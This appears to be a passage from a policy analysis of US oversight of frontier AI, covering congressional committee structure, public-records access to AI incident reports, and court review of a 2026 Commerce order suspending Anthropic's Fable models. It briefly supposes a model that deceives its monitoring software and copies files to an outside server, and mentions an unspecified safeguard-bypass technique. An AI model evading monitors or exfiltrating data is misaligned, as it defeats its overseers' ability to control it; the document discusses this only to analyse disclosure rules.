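The result changes if both agencies need the same superior's permission to report. The probability that at least one agency notices the problem is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. If the superior lets the warning through 60% of the time, Congress hears it 45% of the time. Of the nine percentage points gained by splitting the agency, three come from having a second agency look for problems and six from letting the agencies report separately.

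Free-riding can eliminate the gain. If each agency relies on the other and notices the hazard only 35% of the time, each warns Congress 21% of the time. The chance that at least one of them warns Congress is then 38%, which is lower than with a single agency. At these reporting rates, splitting the agency makes a warning more likely only if each half notices the hazard at least 40% of the time.

Shared evidence has a milder effect. Suppose both agencies depend on the same company data, so they either both notice the hazard or both miss it. They notice it half the time, and at least one then speaks up with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84. Legislators therefore learn of the hazard 42% of the time, the same as with one agency.

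| Arrangement | Chance that each agency notices | Chance that Congress hears |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | 0.7 | 42% |
| Two independent agencies | 0.5 | 51% |
| Two agencies, one superior decides on reports | 0.5 | 45% |
| Two agencies that rely on each other | 0.35 | 38% |
| Two agencies that share the same evidence | 0.5 | 42% |

Supporters of a central agency could fairly object that pooling experts might let it notice far more than 70% of hazards. It would have to notice 85% to match two independent agencies. A legal duty that raised its reporting rate from 60% to 90% would also help, because legislators would then learn of 63% of hazards, well above the share they learn of from two agencies without the duty. Two independent agencies under the same duty would bring that share to 70%. In this example, a reporting duty helps more than a second agency, although combining them helps most.

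Extra agencies also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly warns Congress about one harmless model in ten, two independent agencies will produce at least one false warning for 19% of harmless models. Congress then has to sort the true warnings from the false ones.

### Eighty-eight committees

Congress divides that work among many committees. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it merged many agencies into the Department of Homeland Security but did little to merge its own committees. The 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks, reported in 2004 that the new department's leaders were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees.

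The commission recommended that each chamber choose one permanent committee to lead oversight of homeland security. It called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and offered two ways to fix it. One was a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised the US nuclear programme after the Second World War. The other was a single committee in each chamber with power over both intelligence law and spending.

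It also proposed ways to keep such a committee from becoming partisan or isolated. The majority party should have no more than one extra seat. Members should serve without term limits so that they can build expertise. Some should also sit on the committees for the armed services, the judiciary, foreign affairs and defence spending, which would bring those committees' concerns into its discussions.

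Congress followed only part of this advice. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005 and the Senate gave the lead to an existing committee, but other committees kept much of their jurisdiction. Later counts put the number of panels involved at more than 100.

The count of 88 shows how heavy the demands on the department were, but not how much each committee learned. If ten panels ask for the same briefing, nine of the briefings may be wasted. But a committee that handles immigration will ask different questions from one that handles cybersecurity, so some of the apparent duplication was probably useful.

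In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell compares unified and overlapping arrangements for intelligence agencies and for the committees that oversee them, treating the two choices as connected. Her analysis is institutional and theoretical, with no statistical test. Unification can improve coordination and reduce duplicated effort, while overlap provides competition and a backup when one body fails. She finds that no structure serves every goal best, and cautions against assuming that merging agencies or committees is necessarily an improvement.

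Her approach suggests considering the number of agencies and the number of committees together. A single agency may receive contradictory demands if it answers to many committees. When several agencies answer to one committee, its members can compare different accounts. Scrutiny is probably most at risk when one agency answers to one committee, because the members depend on a single source for information and outsiders depend on those members.

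*Influencing the Bureaucracy*, by Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014), provides the most direct statistical evidence on committees. It uses a survey of senior federal executives from 2007 and 2008, to which about 2,400 people replied, roughly a third of those approached. The survey measured how much influence executives thought Congress and the White House had over their agencies. The paper also places the policy views of agencies, committees and the president on a common scale. It then compares different agencies, as well as executives within the same agency.

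"Influencing the Bureaucracy: The Irony of Congressional Oversight" found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees were involved. The irony is that individual members benefit from a seat on a committee with a say over an agency, since it helps them win credit with voters, but adding committees may weaken Congress as a whole. One plausible reason is that committees give conflicting instructions, so officials can choose the ones they like. Another is that committees may free-ride on each other's oversight, much as agencies do in Ting's model.

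The finding relies on executives' impressions, and agencies with many committees may differ from others in ways that also increase the president's influence. Comparing executives within an agency only partly solves this problem. More importantly, the finding is about influence rather than information. A dozen committees could learn a great deal about an agency, publish most of it and still fail to change what the agency does.

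AI is especially likely to fall under a dozen committees. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (July 2023) counted at least 10 hearings on AI since that March, across eight committees or subcommittees. It called for a committee dedicated to technology. Three years later, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act faced the same division of jurisdiction when they split up their bill.

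### The proposals for an AI committee

Democrats revived the idea of a dedicated committee after winning both chambers in November 2026. They have discussed a select committee, which one chamber sets up for a particular purpose, and a joint committee, which has members from both the House and the Senate. Either may lack the power to send bills to the floor unless the chambers grant it. Without that power, it can hold hearings and write reports while other committees do the legislating.

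John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, suggested a select committee in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, saying it could "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Hickenlooper, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, released a plan that included a bipartisan joint committee and stronger oversight by the existing committees (Giella, 2026). He would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until lawmakers cut its funding in 1995.

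Outside Congress, the think tank Center for American Progress also supports the idea in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It is particularly concerned about AI systems that automate AI research.

Senators who lead or expect to lead committees have been less enthusiastic. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the health and labour committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the Republican who currently chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

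Van Hollen lost the leadership race to Chuck Schumer on 1 December (CBS News, *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*). Schumer hasn't said whether he wants an AI committee. In the House, accounts differ on the plans of Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker. On 30 November, Solender and Curi (2026) wrote in *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* that he was creating a select committee on AI. A day later, Lau and colleagues reported only that he had declined in October to rule one out. According to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections*, decisions about select committees will appear in the rules the House adopts when the new Congress meets, so the House should settle the matter in January.

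Hickenlooper's committee would work alongside the existing ones, which Van Hollen wanted to strengthen, so neither Democratic senator had clearly proposed what Cruz opposed. The Commerce, Judiciary and Intelligence committees would presumably keep sending their own requests to the AI overseer, and the new committee would add more. If the pattern Clinton, Lewis and Selin found holds for AI, an extra committee won't strengthen Congress against the White House unless it also gets the others to coordinate.

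It could still help legislators learn, because its staff would have time to understand how a model test works. A committee that holds one AI hearing a year can't expect that of its own staff. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could supply similar expertise to every committee without giving any of them control of the subject. For scrutiny alone, reviving the office may be the better part of Van Hollen's plan.

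The Senate tried a central forum on AI in 2023, when Schumer organised nine "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and other guests spoke to senators behind closed doors. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that neither the press nor the public could watch and that the Senate released no comprehensive record. House and Senate committees held separate hearings in spring 2023, which may have looked disorganised, but committee hearings are normally public and leave a transcript.

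Hickok and Rotenberg also think that the forums' secrecy contributed to the later failure of several AI bills. That is harder to establish, because bills fail for many reasons and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The forums were not a committee and had no subpoena power, and Schumer could have opened them to the public. But they show that a leader can bring an issue together in one place and leave outsiders knowing less about it.

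### Who got to question Nvidia

A dispute over Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, shows how the existing division of work can go wrong. Three House committees (Foreign Affairs, Intelligence, and the select committee on competition with China) planned to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, together. They wanted to know whether the company's advanced chips had reached China in breach of export controls. Shortly before the interview, scheduled for 1 December, Republicans removed the Intelligence Committee from it.

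The other two committees would cover unclassified matters and the Intelligence Committee would hold its own classified session, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). A Republican spokesperson for the Intelligence Committee said this would use the limited time of Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer efficiently. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, added that classified material might otherwise spill into the unclassified interviews. That is a real danger, because a member who has read classified reports can reveal something by how they word a question.

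Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, said its regular intelligence briefings made members "uniquely positioned" to ask how buyers might have evaded the controls. A Democratic spokesperson said Crawford had not yet formally requested the classified interview. If it never takes place, the members with the most relevant background will not have asked any questions. Even in the session that went ahead, the plan was for only four members to ask questions, behind closed doors, with a transcript.

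Fragmentation contributed to this outcome because members with different pieces of the evidence sat on different committees. They could have served together on a single AI committee with cross-membership of the kind the 9/11 Commission recommended. But Solender and Curi report that Democrats had no part in the decision. The majority party decided who would attend, and it would have the same power over a single committee unless the rules gave the minority a right to take part.

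Separate committees also allowed the dispute to continue. Himes has promised that the Intelligence Committee will pursue the matter next year, when Democrats take charge of the committee. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that members plan into AI companies, including questions about Nvidia from Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican. Members generally can't issue subpoenas on their own, but they can write to companies and publish the letters.

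The Foreign Affairs chairman's release of chip approval records in November supports the same conclusion, since he and the administration belong to the same party. If an AI committee had held exclusive control over chip exports, its chair would have decided whether to release the records. That chair might have released them too, or might have been closer to the White House.

### One committee or a second bottleneck

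A new AI committee would end the present fragmentation only if the other committees gave up much of their jurisdiction. Warnings about AI would then reach Congress through one chair, who could have considerable discretion. For example, the chair of the House's main oversight committee typically has to consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, but National Law Review regards this as little restraint. With several committees, someone whom one chair ignores can try another.

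To extend the example of the hazardous model to this stage, suppose that one agency warns Congress 42% of the time and a single expert committee takes up 70% of the warnings it gets. Congress then looks into 29% of hazards. If the same warnings go to two less expert committees, and each independently takes up half of them, at least one committee acts on 75% of the warnings and Congress looks into about 32% of hazards. This advantage is small, and it would disappear if the single committee were slightly better or if both chairs followed the same party leader's instructions about what to investigate.

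Committees under the same party leadership are in this respect like agencies under the same superior. The House and Senate offer more protection when different parties control them, because each chamber can then investigate matters that the other's majority would rather avoid. A joint committee with exclusive jurisdiction would give up some of that protection. The loss may not be obvious while Democrats control both chambers, but a committee set up in 2027 could still exist after the next change of majority.

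A select committee that adds expertise without taking powers from other committees looks like the safer choice for scrutiny. It would do less to strengthen Congress against the president, and companies would still receive overlapping requests. The select committee could reduce that burden by scheduling joint briefings and sharing the documents it obtains, as long as other committees could still ask for more.

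## How does an agency's legal form change what the public can see?

A journalist might obtain an AI developer's incident report within months or have to wait until the 2030s, depending on which office received it. Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models deceived the software monitoring it and copied files to an outside server. The company writes a ten-page report. The first page gives the date and a plain account of what happened, the middle pages describe the weakness the model exploited and how the company trained the model, and the last page lists what the company has done since.

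The company files this report in turn with an office in the Commerce Department, a commission such as the FTC, the intelligence director's office, a White House task force and California's emergency services office.

### A Commerce Department office

FOIA covers the Commerce Department, including CAISI, so anyone can ask for the report without giving a reason. If officials refuse, the requester can sue, and the department must justify its refusal to a judge. The department must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the secret parts, so a requester has a fair claim to at least the first page.

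In practice, many FOIA requesters get no records. Federal agencies granted slightly under half of requests in fiscal year 2025, the lowest share since 2010, according to New York Times figures cited in Reason's *Trump promised transparency. His administration keeps finding new ways to hide records* (2026). A requester also has to suspect that the report exists, since FOIA doesn't generally require an agency to announce what it has received.

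Of FOIA's nine exemptions, the one most likely to affect this report protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A company once had to show that disclosure would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, and now it is enough that the company customarily and actually keeps the information private, at least if the government promised confidentiality. The pages on training would almost certainly qualify. The account of the incident is harder to call commercial, but the company would probably try, and it can sue to stop a release.

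Civilian departments also use the exemption for classified information. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) describes an April ruling that let the Commerce Department withhold proposals to add foreign companies to its export-restriction list. The judge accepted that disclosure could, among other things, reveal the targets of foreign intelligence. Commerce might withhold the pages on the weakness the model exploited if officials had properly classified them.

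The third important exemption applies where another statute requires secrecy. That statute must either leave officials no discretion to release the information or specify what they should withhold. Congress passed such a statute in 2002 for information that companies volunteer about critical infrastructure. A law creating a new AI office could exempt every incident report from FOIA in a single sentence. Placing the office in a civilian department would then do little to help anyone requesting a report.

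### What a commission adds

FOIA also covers the FTC, but the commission's own statute can make it more secretive than Commerce. If a company hands over a document in an FTC investigation, either because it is compelled to or voluntarily to avoid being compelled, FOIA doesn't require the commission to release it. The public could then be unable to see even the first page of the incident report.

A commission is more open about its deliberations than an agency with a single head. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires an agency to let the public watch its meetings if it is headed by two or more members, most of whom the president appointed to that position with the Senate's consent. About 50 agencies qualify, including the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ACUS's *Government in the Sunshine Act*. Digital Media Law Project's *Access to Federal Agency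 Meetings* gives the Environmental Protection Agency as an example of one that doesn't, because a single administrator runs it.

The act excludes agencies led by one person because it regulates deliberation among members. It defines a meeting as a discussion among enough members to take action for the agency, which an administrator who can act alone never needs. The administrator will talk to staff before deciding, but the act doesn't open staff discussions at commissions either.

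The procedure, as set out in govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, is fairly demanding:

1. The commission normally announces the time, place and subject of a meeting at least a week ahead.
2. To close any part of it, a majority of all the members must vote to do so. The commission publishes each member's vote within a day, usually with a written explanation and a list of the people it expects to attend.
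3. It keeps a transcript or recording of the closed part, or in some cases detailed minutes, and releases whatever isn't exempt.
4. Anyone can sue over a violation, and the commission has to defend its decision.

Commissioners could close a discussion of the incident report on grounds such as trade secrecy, classification or the needs of an investigation. The public would still usually learn that the commissioners had met, roughly what they discussed and who had voted to close the meeting. Commissioners can avoid even this disclosure by circulating written papers and voting on them without meeting. The open-meetings law therefore makes commissions modestly more open than single-headed agencies, but it does little to make the report itself public.

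The Super Intelligence Force almost certainly doesn't have to open its meetings under the Sunshine Act, although its four leaders make it look somewhat like a commission. The D.C. Circuit (1981), the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ruled that the act didn't apply to the board that oversaw Chrysler's government-backed loans. The board's members served because they held other offices, and the president had not appointed them to the board itself. The task force's leaders also hold other posts, and the Senate has not confirmed any of them to lead the task force.

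A separate law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, opens the meetings of many advisory groups with members from outside government to the public. But in a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the D.C. Circuit held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. It isn't publicly clear whether the current task force's outside participants, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, have either.

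### The intelligence director's office

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is also an agency under FOIA, so the same journalist could send it the same request, but the answer would probably be less useful. A statute requires the director to protect intelligence sources and methods, and courts usually defer to the government's judgement about what would expose them. Officials can also refuse to confirm or deny that they have a record if its existence is classified.

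If the office had only a company's account of its own software failure, it might have to release part of it, because such an account isn't an intelligence source. But analysts would probably combine the account with intelligence about, for example, whether a foreign government had tried to exploit the same weakness, and they could classify the result. The government generally can't classify the company's own copy merely because it received one, so the company could still publish its account, though it might have little reason to.

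### White House advisers

The original 1966 FOIA didn't mention the president's own offices. In *Soucie v. David* (1971), the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered one of them, the Office of Science and Technology, because the office had "substantial independent authority" to evaluate federal research. Congress amended the act in 1974 to cover the Executive Office of the President, the group of bodies that work most closely with the president. But the committee that settled the final text said it didn't mean to include the president's immediate personal staff or units whose only function was to advise and assist the president.

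The Supreme Court relied on that explanation in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980). Journalists and others had requested notes of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls. The Court held that FOIA didn't reach notes he had made as a presidential adviser. Requesters couldn't get the notes from his time as secretary of state either, because he had already moved them to the Library of Congress and the State Department no longer had them. An agency that sent its only copy of an incident report to the White House might be able to refuse a request on similar grounds, though federal record-keeping law is meant to prevent this.

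The hardest case for later courts was the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president but also has a large permanent staff. The Department of Justice concluded in 1978 that FOIA covered the council, then changed its mind in 1993. The D.C. Circuit's *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996) settled the matter in the government's favour, over one judge's dissent. The court asked three questions about the council:

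- How closely does it work with the president?
- Does it have a self-contained structure?
- What authority has it received?

The council had the structure of an agency, with about 150 staff, its own budget and clear lines of command. But the president chaired it, and the court thought its closeness to him mattered much more than its structure. The judges also found that the council had no substantial authority of its own. The court decided the case without ruling on the government's argument that FOIA requests would make the president too cautious in discussing national security.

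If the developer files its incident report with a White House unit of this kind, nobody has a right to see it under FOIA. The Presidential Records Act applies instead. It generally opens a president's records five years after he leaves office, or up to 12 years after for national defence material and some other categories. A report filed now would open in January 2034 at the earliest, and possibly not until 2041. In the meantime, outsiders can't ask a court to enforce the act's record-keeping rules, although they can ask one to enforce the rules for an agency's records. The Justice Department has also fought in court to overturn the act, according to Reason.

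### Is the Super Intelligence Force an agency?

No court appears to have ruled on whether FOIA covers the Super Intelligence Force, but the test used in *Armstrong* favours the government. The task force is close to the president, and it may lack a self-contained structure because its leaders all have other jobs. Its role also sounds advisory, since Townhall says it will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and recommend improvements. The closest precedent is probably a White House task force on regulatory relief, made up of senior advisers. The D.C. Circuit held in 1993 that FOIA didn't apply to that group, even though it could give agencies some direction on their rules.

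Someone requesting the task force's records could argue that it is an agency because it also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. The court has treated the Council on Environmental Quality, another White House body, as an agency partly because it coordinated federal programmes. But the NSC coordinates policy too, so this argument may fail. Clayton's instruction to Anthropic to help the people affected by its agents' visa applications is better evidence, because he wasn't advising the president when he gave it.

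The litigation over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025, could weaken even that evidence. A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, requested records about DOGE from the White House budget office and from DOGE itself. The budget office agreed to process the requests. DOGE refused, claiming that it was "not an 'agency'" under FOIA, according to *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. DOGE Service* (2025). The judge disagreed in a preliminary ruling that March. He found that DOGE probably had substantial independent authority, partly because Trump had ordered it to "implement" an agenda and not just advise on one.

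The government then produced a statement from DOGE's administrator that DOGE had no authority over the teams working inside agencies. The judge let the group question her and obtain some documents to test this claim. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to narrow these inquiries. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*, the Court added that a body's status can't "turn on the entity's ability to persuade". If Anthropic chose to do what Clayton asked, a court might treat his instruction as persuasion.

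The watchdog group dropped its questions about DOGE's internal recommendations, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the rest. The government appealed again. The Supreme Court took the case in October 2026 and should decide by the summer of 2027, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid*. The dispute is now about whether, and how far, a requester can gather evidence about a White House body's powers before a court decides if FOIA applies.

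The government says that such inquiries intrude on presidential advisers and would give the group much of what it originally asked for. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (2026) replies that without them a president could avoid FOIA by placing a powerful body in the White House and obscuring what it does. The government's concern is reasonable for a few advisers who write memos. The group's argument is stronger when the body's powers are in doubt, because the requester has to prove that the body is an agency, as the Second Circuit held in another case about the NSC. Anyone who sued over the Super Intelligence Force and could not gather evidence would have to rely on what the White House and the press had already disclosed.

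Delay helps the government. The watchdog group made its requests in January 2025. DOGE's temporary organisation expired in July 2026, although a federal judge has found that DOGE's work didn't end then, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*. The AI task force should deliver its first report to Trump months before the Supreme Court rules.

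Even if FOIA doesn't cover the task force, it covers the agencies its leaders run. If the developer's report is in the FTC's files, the FTC can't put it beyond FOIA just by discussing it at a task force meeting. Notes that Clayton makes as an adviser to Trump are more like Kissinger's. In *Armstrong*, the D.C. Circuit noted that officials with two roles pose a difficulty but didn't have to resolve it. The government could therefore argue that a document belongs to Clayton's White House role, and a requester might have to sue to find out.

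### What California publishes and what it keeps secret

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has separate rules for the documents that companies publish and the reports they send to the state. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must normally describe the type of material removed and the reason, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years.

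California exempts reports of AI safety incidents from its public records act, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, and members of the public can report one too. The law also exempts employees' warnings and the summaries that large companies send the state about risks from using their models internally. A journalist therefore has a weaker claim to an incident report in California than at the Commerce Department, which would have to justify each deletion.

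The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The developer in the example would have to report that its model deceived the company's monitoring systems only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state can pass the report to the legislature, the governor or federal officials. From January 2027, the emergency services office must also produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because there are few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out a lot to stop readers from guessing which company an incident involved.

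| Recipient | Who can request the report | What officials could withhold | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce office | Anyone | Trade secrets, confidential business information, classified passages | Nothing on a fixed date |
| FTC | Anyone | All of it, if the FTC obtained it in an investigation | Notice of any formal meeting, normally a week ahead, and any vote to close it |
| Intelligence director's office | Anyone | Probably most of it, and perhaps whether it exists | Nothing on a fixed date |
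| White House unit that only advises | Nobody, until five years after the president leaves office | All of it until then, and some material for up to 12 years | Nothing before then |
| California's emergency services office | Nobody, under the state's records law | All of it | Anonymised, combined information every year from 2027 |

### What preemption would remove

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks while keeping sensitive details confidential. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires annual reports from a new state office. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would displace such duties on developers in both states, along with any in Illinois's SB 315.

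The public would still see some of what these laws make companies publish, because the federal bill also requires safety frameworks and reports on new models. The larger loss would be the states' own copies of incident reports. California's emergency services office could still produce its annual report, but it would have little to include beyond what the public and federal officials chose to send. It is less clear that preemption would reach California's protections for employees who report dangers, which are part of its labour code.

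Trahan's November revision would keep the stronger state laws, so somebody would have to decide what "stronger" means. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is weaker than the 72-hour deadline in the July bill. But California's annual public report may be more useful to outsiders than a faster deadline for incident reports they never see.

California could also choose to stop receiving the reports. AGORA's text of SB 53 lets the emergency services office accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if that rule is at least roughly as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to the state. Developers that opted for the federal rule would meet California's reporting duty by complying with it. They would avoid duplicate paperwork, but California officials would have to ask the federal government what had happened.

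### Access in the European Union and Britain

A developer whose model poses what EU law calls systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Act requires these bodies to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. But the office is part of the European Commission, so the EU's general law on access to documents also applies, and any EU citizen or resident can request the report. The Commission can withhold it to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". It can also withhold the report to protect public security, even if there is such an interest.

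EU law lets a requester argue that the public needs to know about a dangerous model even if disclosure would hurt its developer. FOIA's exemption for business secrets has no equivalent override. The EU argument often fails, though, and EU courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of files, such as those from merger cases, are confidential. The courts might allow the same presumption for the AI Office's files. A requester who is refused can still complain to the European Ombudsman or go to court.

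The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so anyone can request its records under Britain's Freedom of Information Act. Officials who want to withhold records to protect commercial interests must weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure, and the Information Commissioner can overrule them. Two other exemptions are harder to overcome. One protects information that the government received in confidence, and because companies deal with the institute by agreement, they can ask for confidentiality before they hand anything over. The other covers information that comes from or relates to the intelligence services, regardless of the public interest, so the public effectively cannot obtain material that the institute receives from them.

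Because the institute is part of an ordinary department, the public still has a right to request information from it under the Freedom of Information Act. Parliament can deny that right, as it did in 2022 when it excluded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new public funder of high-risk science, from the act.

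## Can courts examine the decisions of a single AI authority?

In a lawsuit, a judge can order an agency to produce documents that a journalist might spend years requesting. How much a lawsuit reveals depends heavily on which law the agency used. In 2026 the Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice, under different laws. The first dispute put officials' emails and reasoning before the courts. The second lasted 18 days and ended without a ruling.

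### What a judge normally sees

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can challenge an agency's final decision in court, meaning one that settles the matter inside the agency and has legal consequences. The judge uses the agency's record to check whether the agency stayed within its legal powers, followed the required procedure and gave a reason that fits the evidence. The record normally leaves out officials' private deliberations, though judges can look further if they see strong signs of bad faith.

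In 2019, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross lost a Supreme Court case over his stated reason for trying to add a citizenship question to the census. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Documents from the lawsuit showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Court found his explanation contrived and sent the decision back to his department.

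For 40 years, judges generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that rule and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They still give weight to an agency's view of the facts, and Congress can still leave some choices to an agency. In an ordinary Administrative Procedure Act case about a frontier model, judges would therefore decide whether using a chatbot counts as an "export", but they would probably defer to officials on whether a foreign spy service might misuse the model.

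### What keeps cases and evidence out of court

To sue, a person or company must have standing, which means the decision caused them a concrete injury that a court can remedy. In December 2025, a judge dismissed several claims about a government-wide email system because the people suing hadn't shown standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Over OPM's Use of Mass Email System Dismissed* (2025). An AI company that has to withdraw a model can easily meet this test, but a researcher who thinks officials wrongly cleared a dangerous model usually can't. Courts are therefore much more likely to examine an overseer's decision when it was too strict than when it was too lenient.

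The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1953, when widows of men killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices let the Air Force withhold the report without reading it themselves. Decades later the families obtained a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. Some statutes let judges read classified evidence privately, but the company's lawyers then can't respond to it.

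Congress can also send every challenge under a law to one court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which lets agencies exclude risky technology suppliers, sends cases straight to the D.C. Circuit. A supplier that challenges its exclusion therefore cannot seek more documents or question witnesses before a trial judge. No other appeals court can issue a conflicting ruling, which removes a common reason for the Supreme Court to take a case.

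Export law restricts judicial review much more broadly. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the government's functions under the Export Control Reform Act are exempt from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Commerce doesn't have to consult the public before it imposes a control. A company can't use the APA to argue that the control is arbitrary, and Commerce has no APA duty to file a record. One argument for the exemption is that export controls often rest on intelligence and may have to change overnight. Congress kept more access for itself than it left to the courts, since the same act lets the chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee obtain export licensing information.

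Courts could very probably still hear constitutional claims despite the exemption. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a dismissed CIA employee could not get APA review, but the Supreme Court let him pursue his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. A developer could likewise argue that officials punished it for its opinions or gave it no fair chance to respond.

A challenger could also argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but courts rarely accept this argument. When a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist, the D.C. Circuit in 2022 required a clear violation of a mandatory limit in the statute, not just an ordinary misreading. It isn't clear how far *Loper Bright* helps in such a case, because the Supreme Court based that decision on the APA's instructions to judges, which don't apply under the export exemption.

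### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses such as hacking. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

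Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. He told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

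Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the export act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

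Neither ground fits the order easily. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. Fable's users send prompts and get answers but never see the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It is therefore doubtful that Anthropic "releases" the technology to them. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

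Commerce's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked on national security at the Justice Department, considered the legal framework at least plausible. But he noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

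### Who saw the evidence

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Officials described the evidence only verbally, though Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique and reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order. It concluded that the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

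David Sacks, who was no longer the White House AI czar, gave the government's version. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought the flaw gave users something like a working cyber weapon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate, although it also develops its own AI models.

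The public learned the letter's contents only because somebody leaked it. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg published it a day later. In the letter, Lutnick referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Sacks put more weight on the failed safeguards. The two explanations are compatible, but in an APA case a judge could have asked which one Lutnick relied on and what evidence he had for it.

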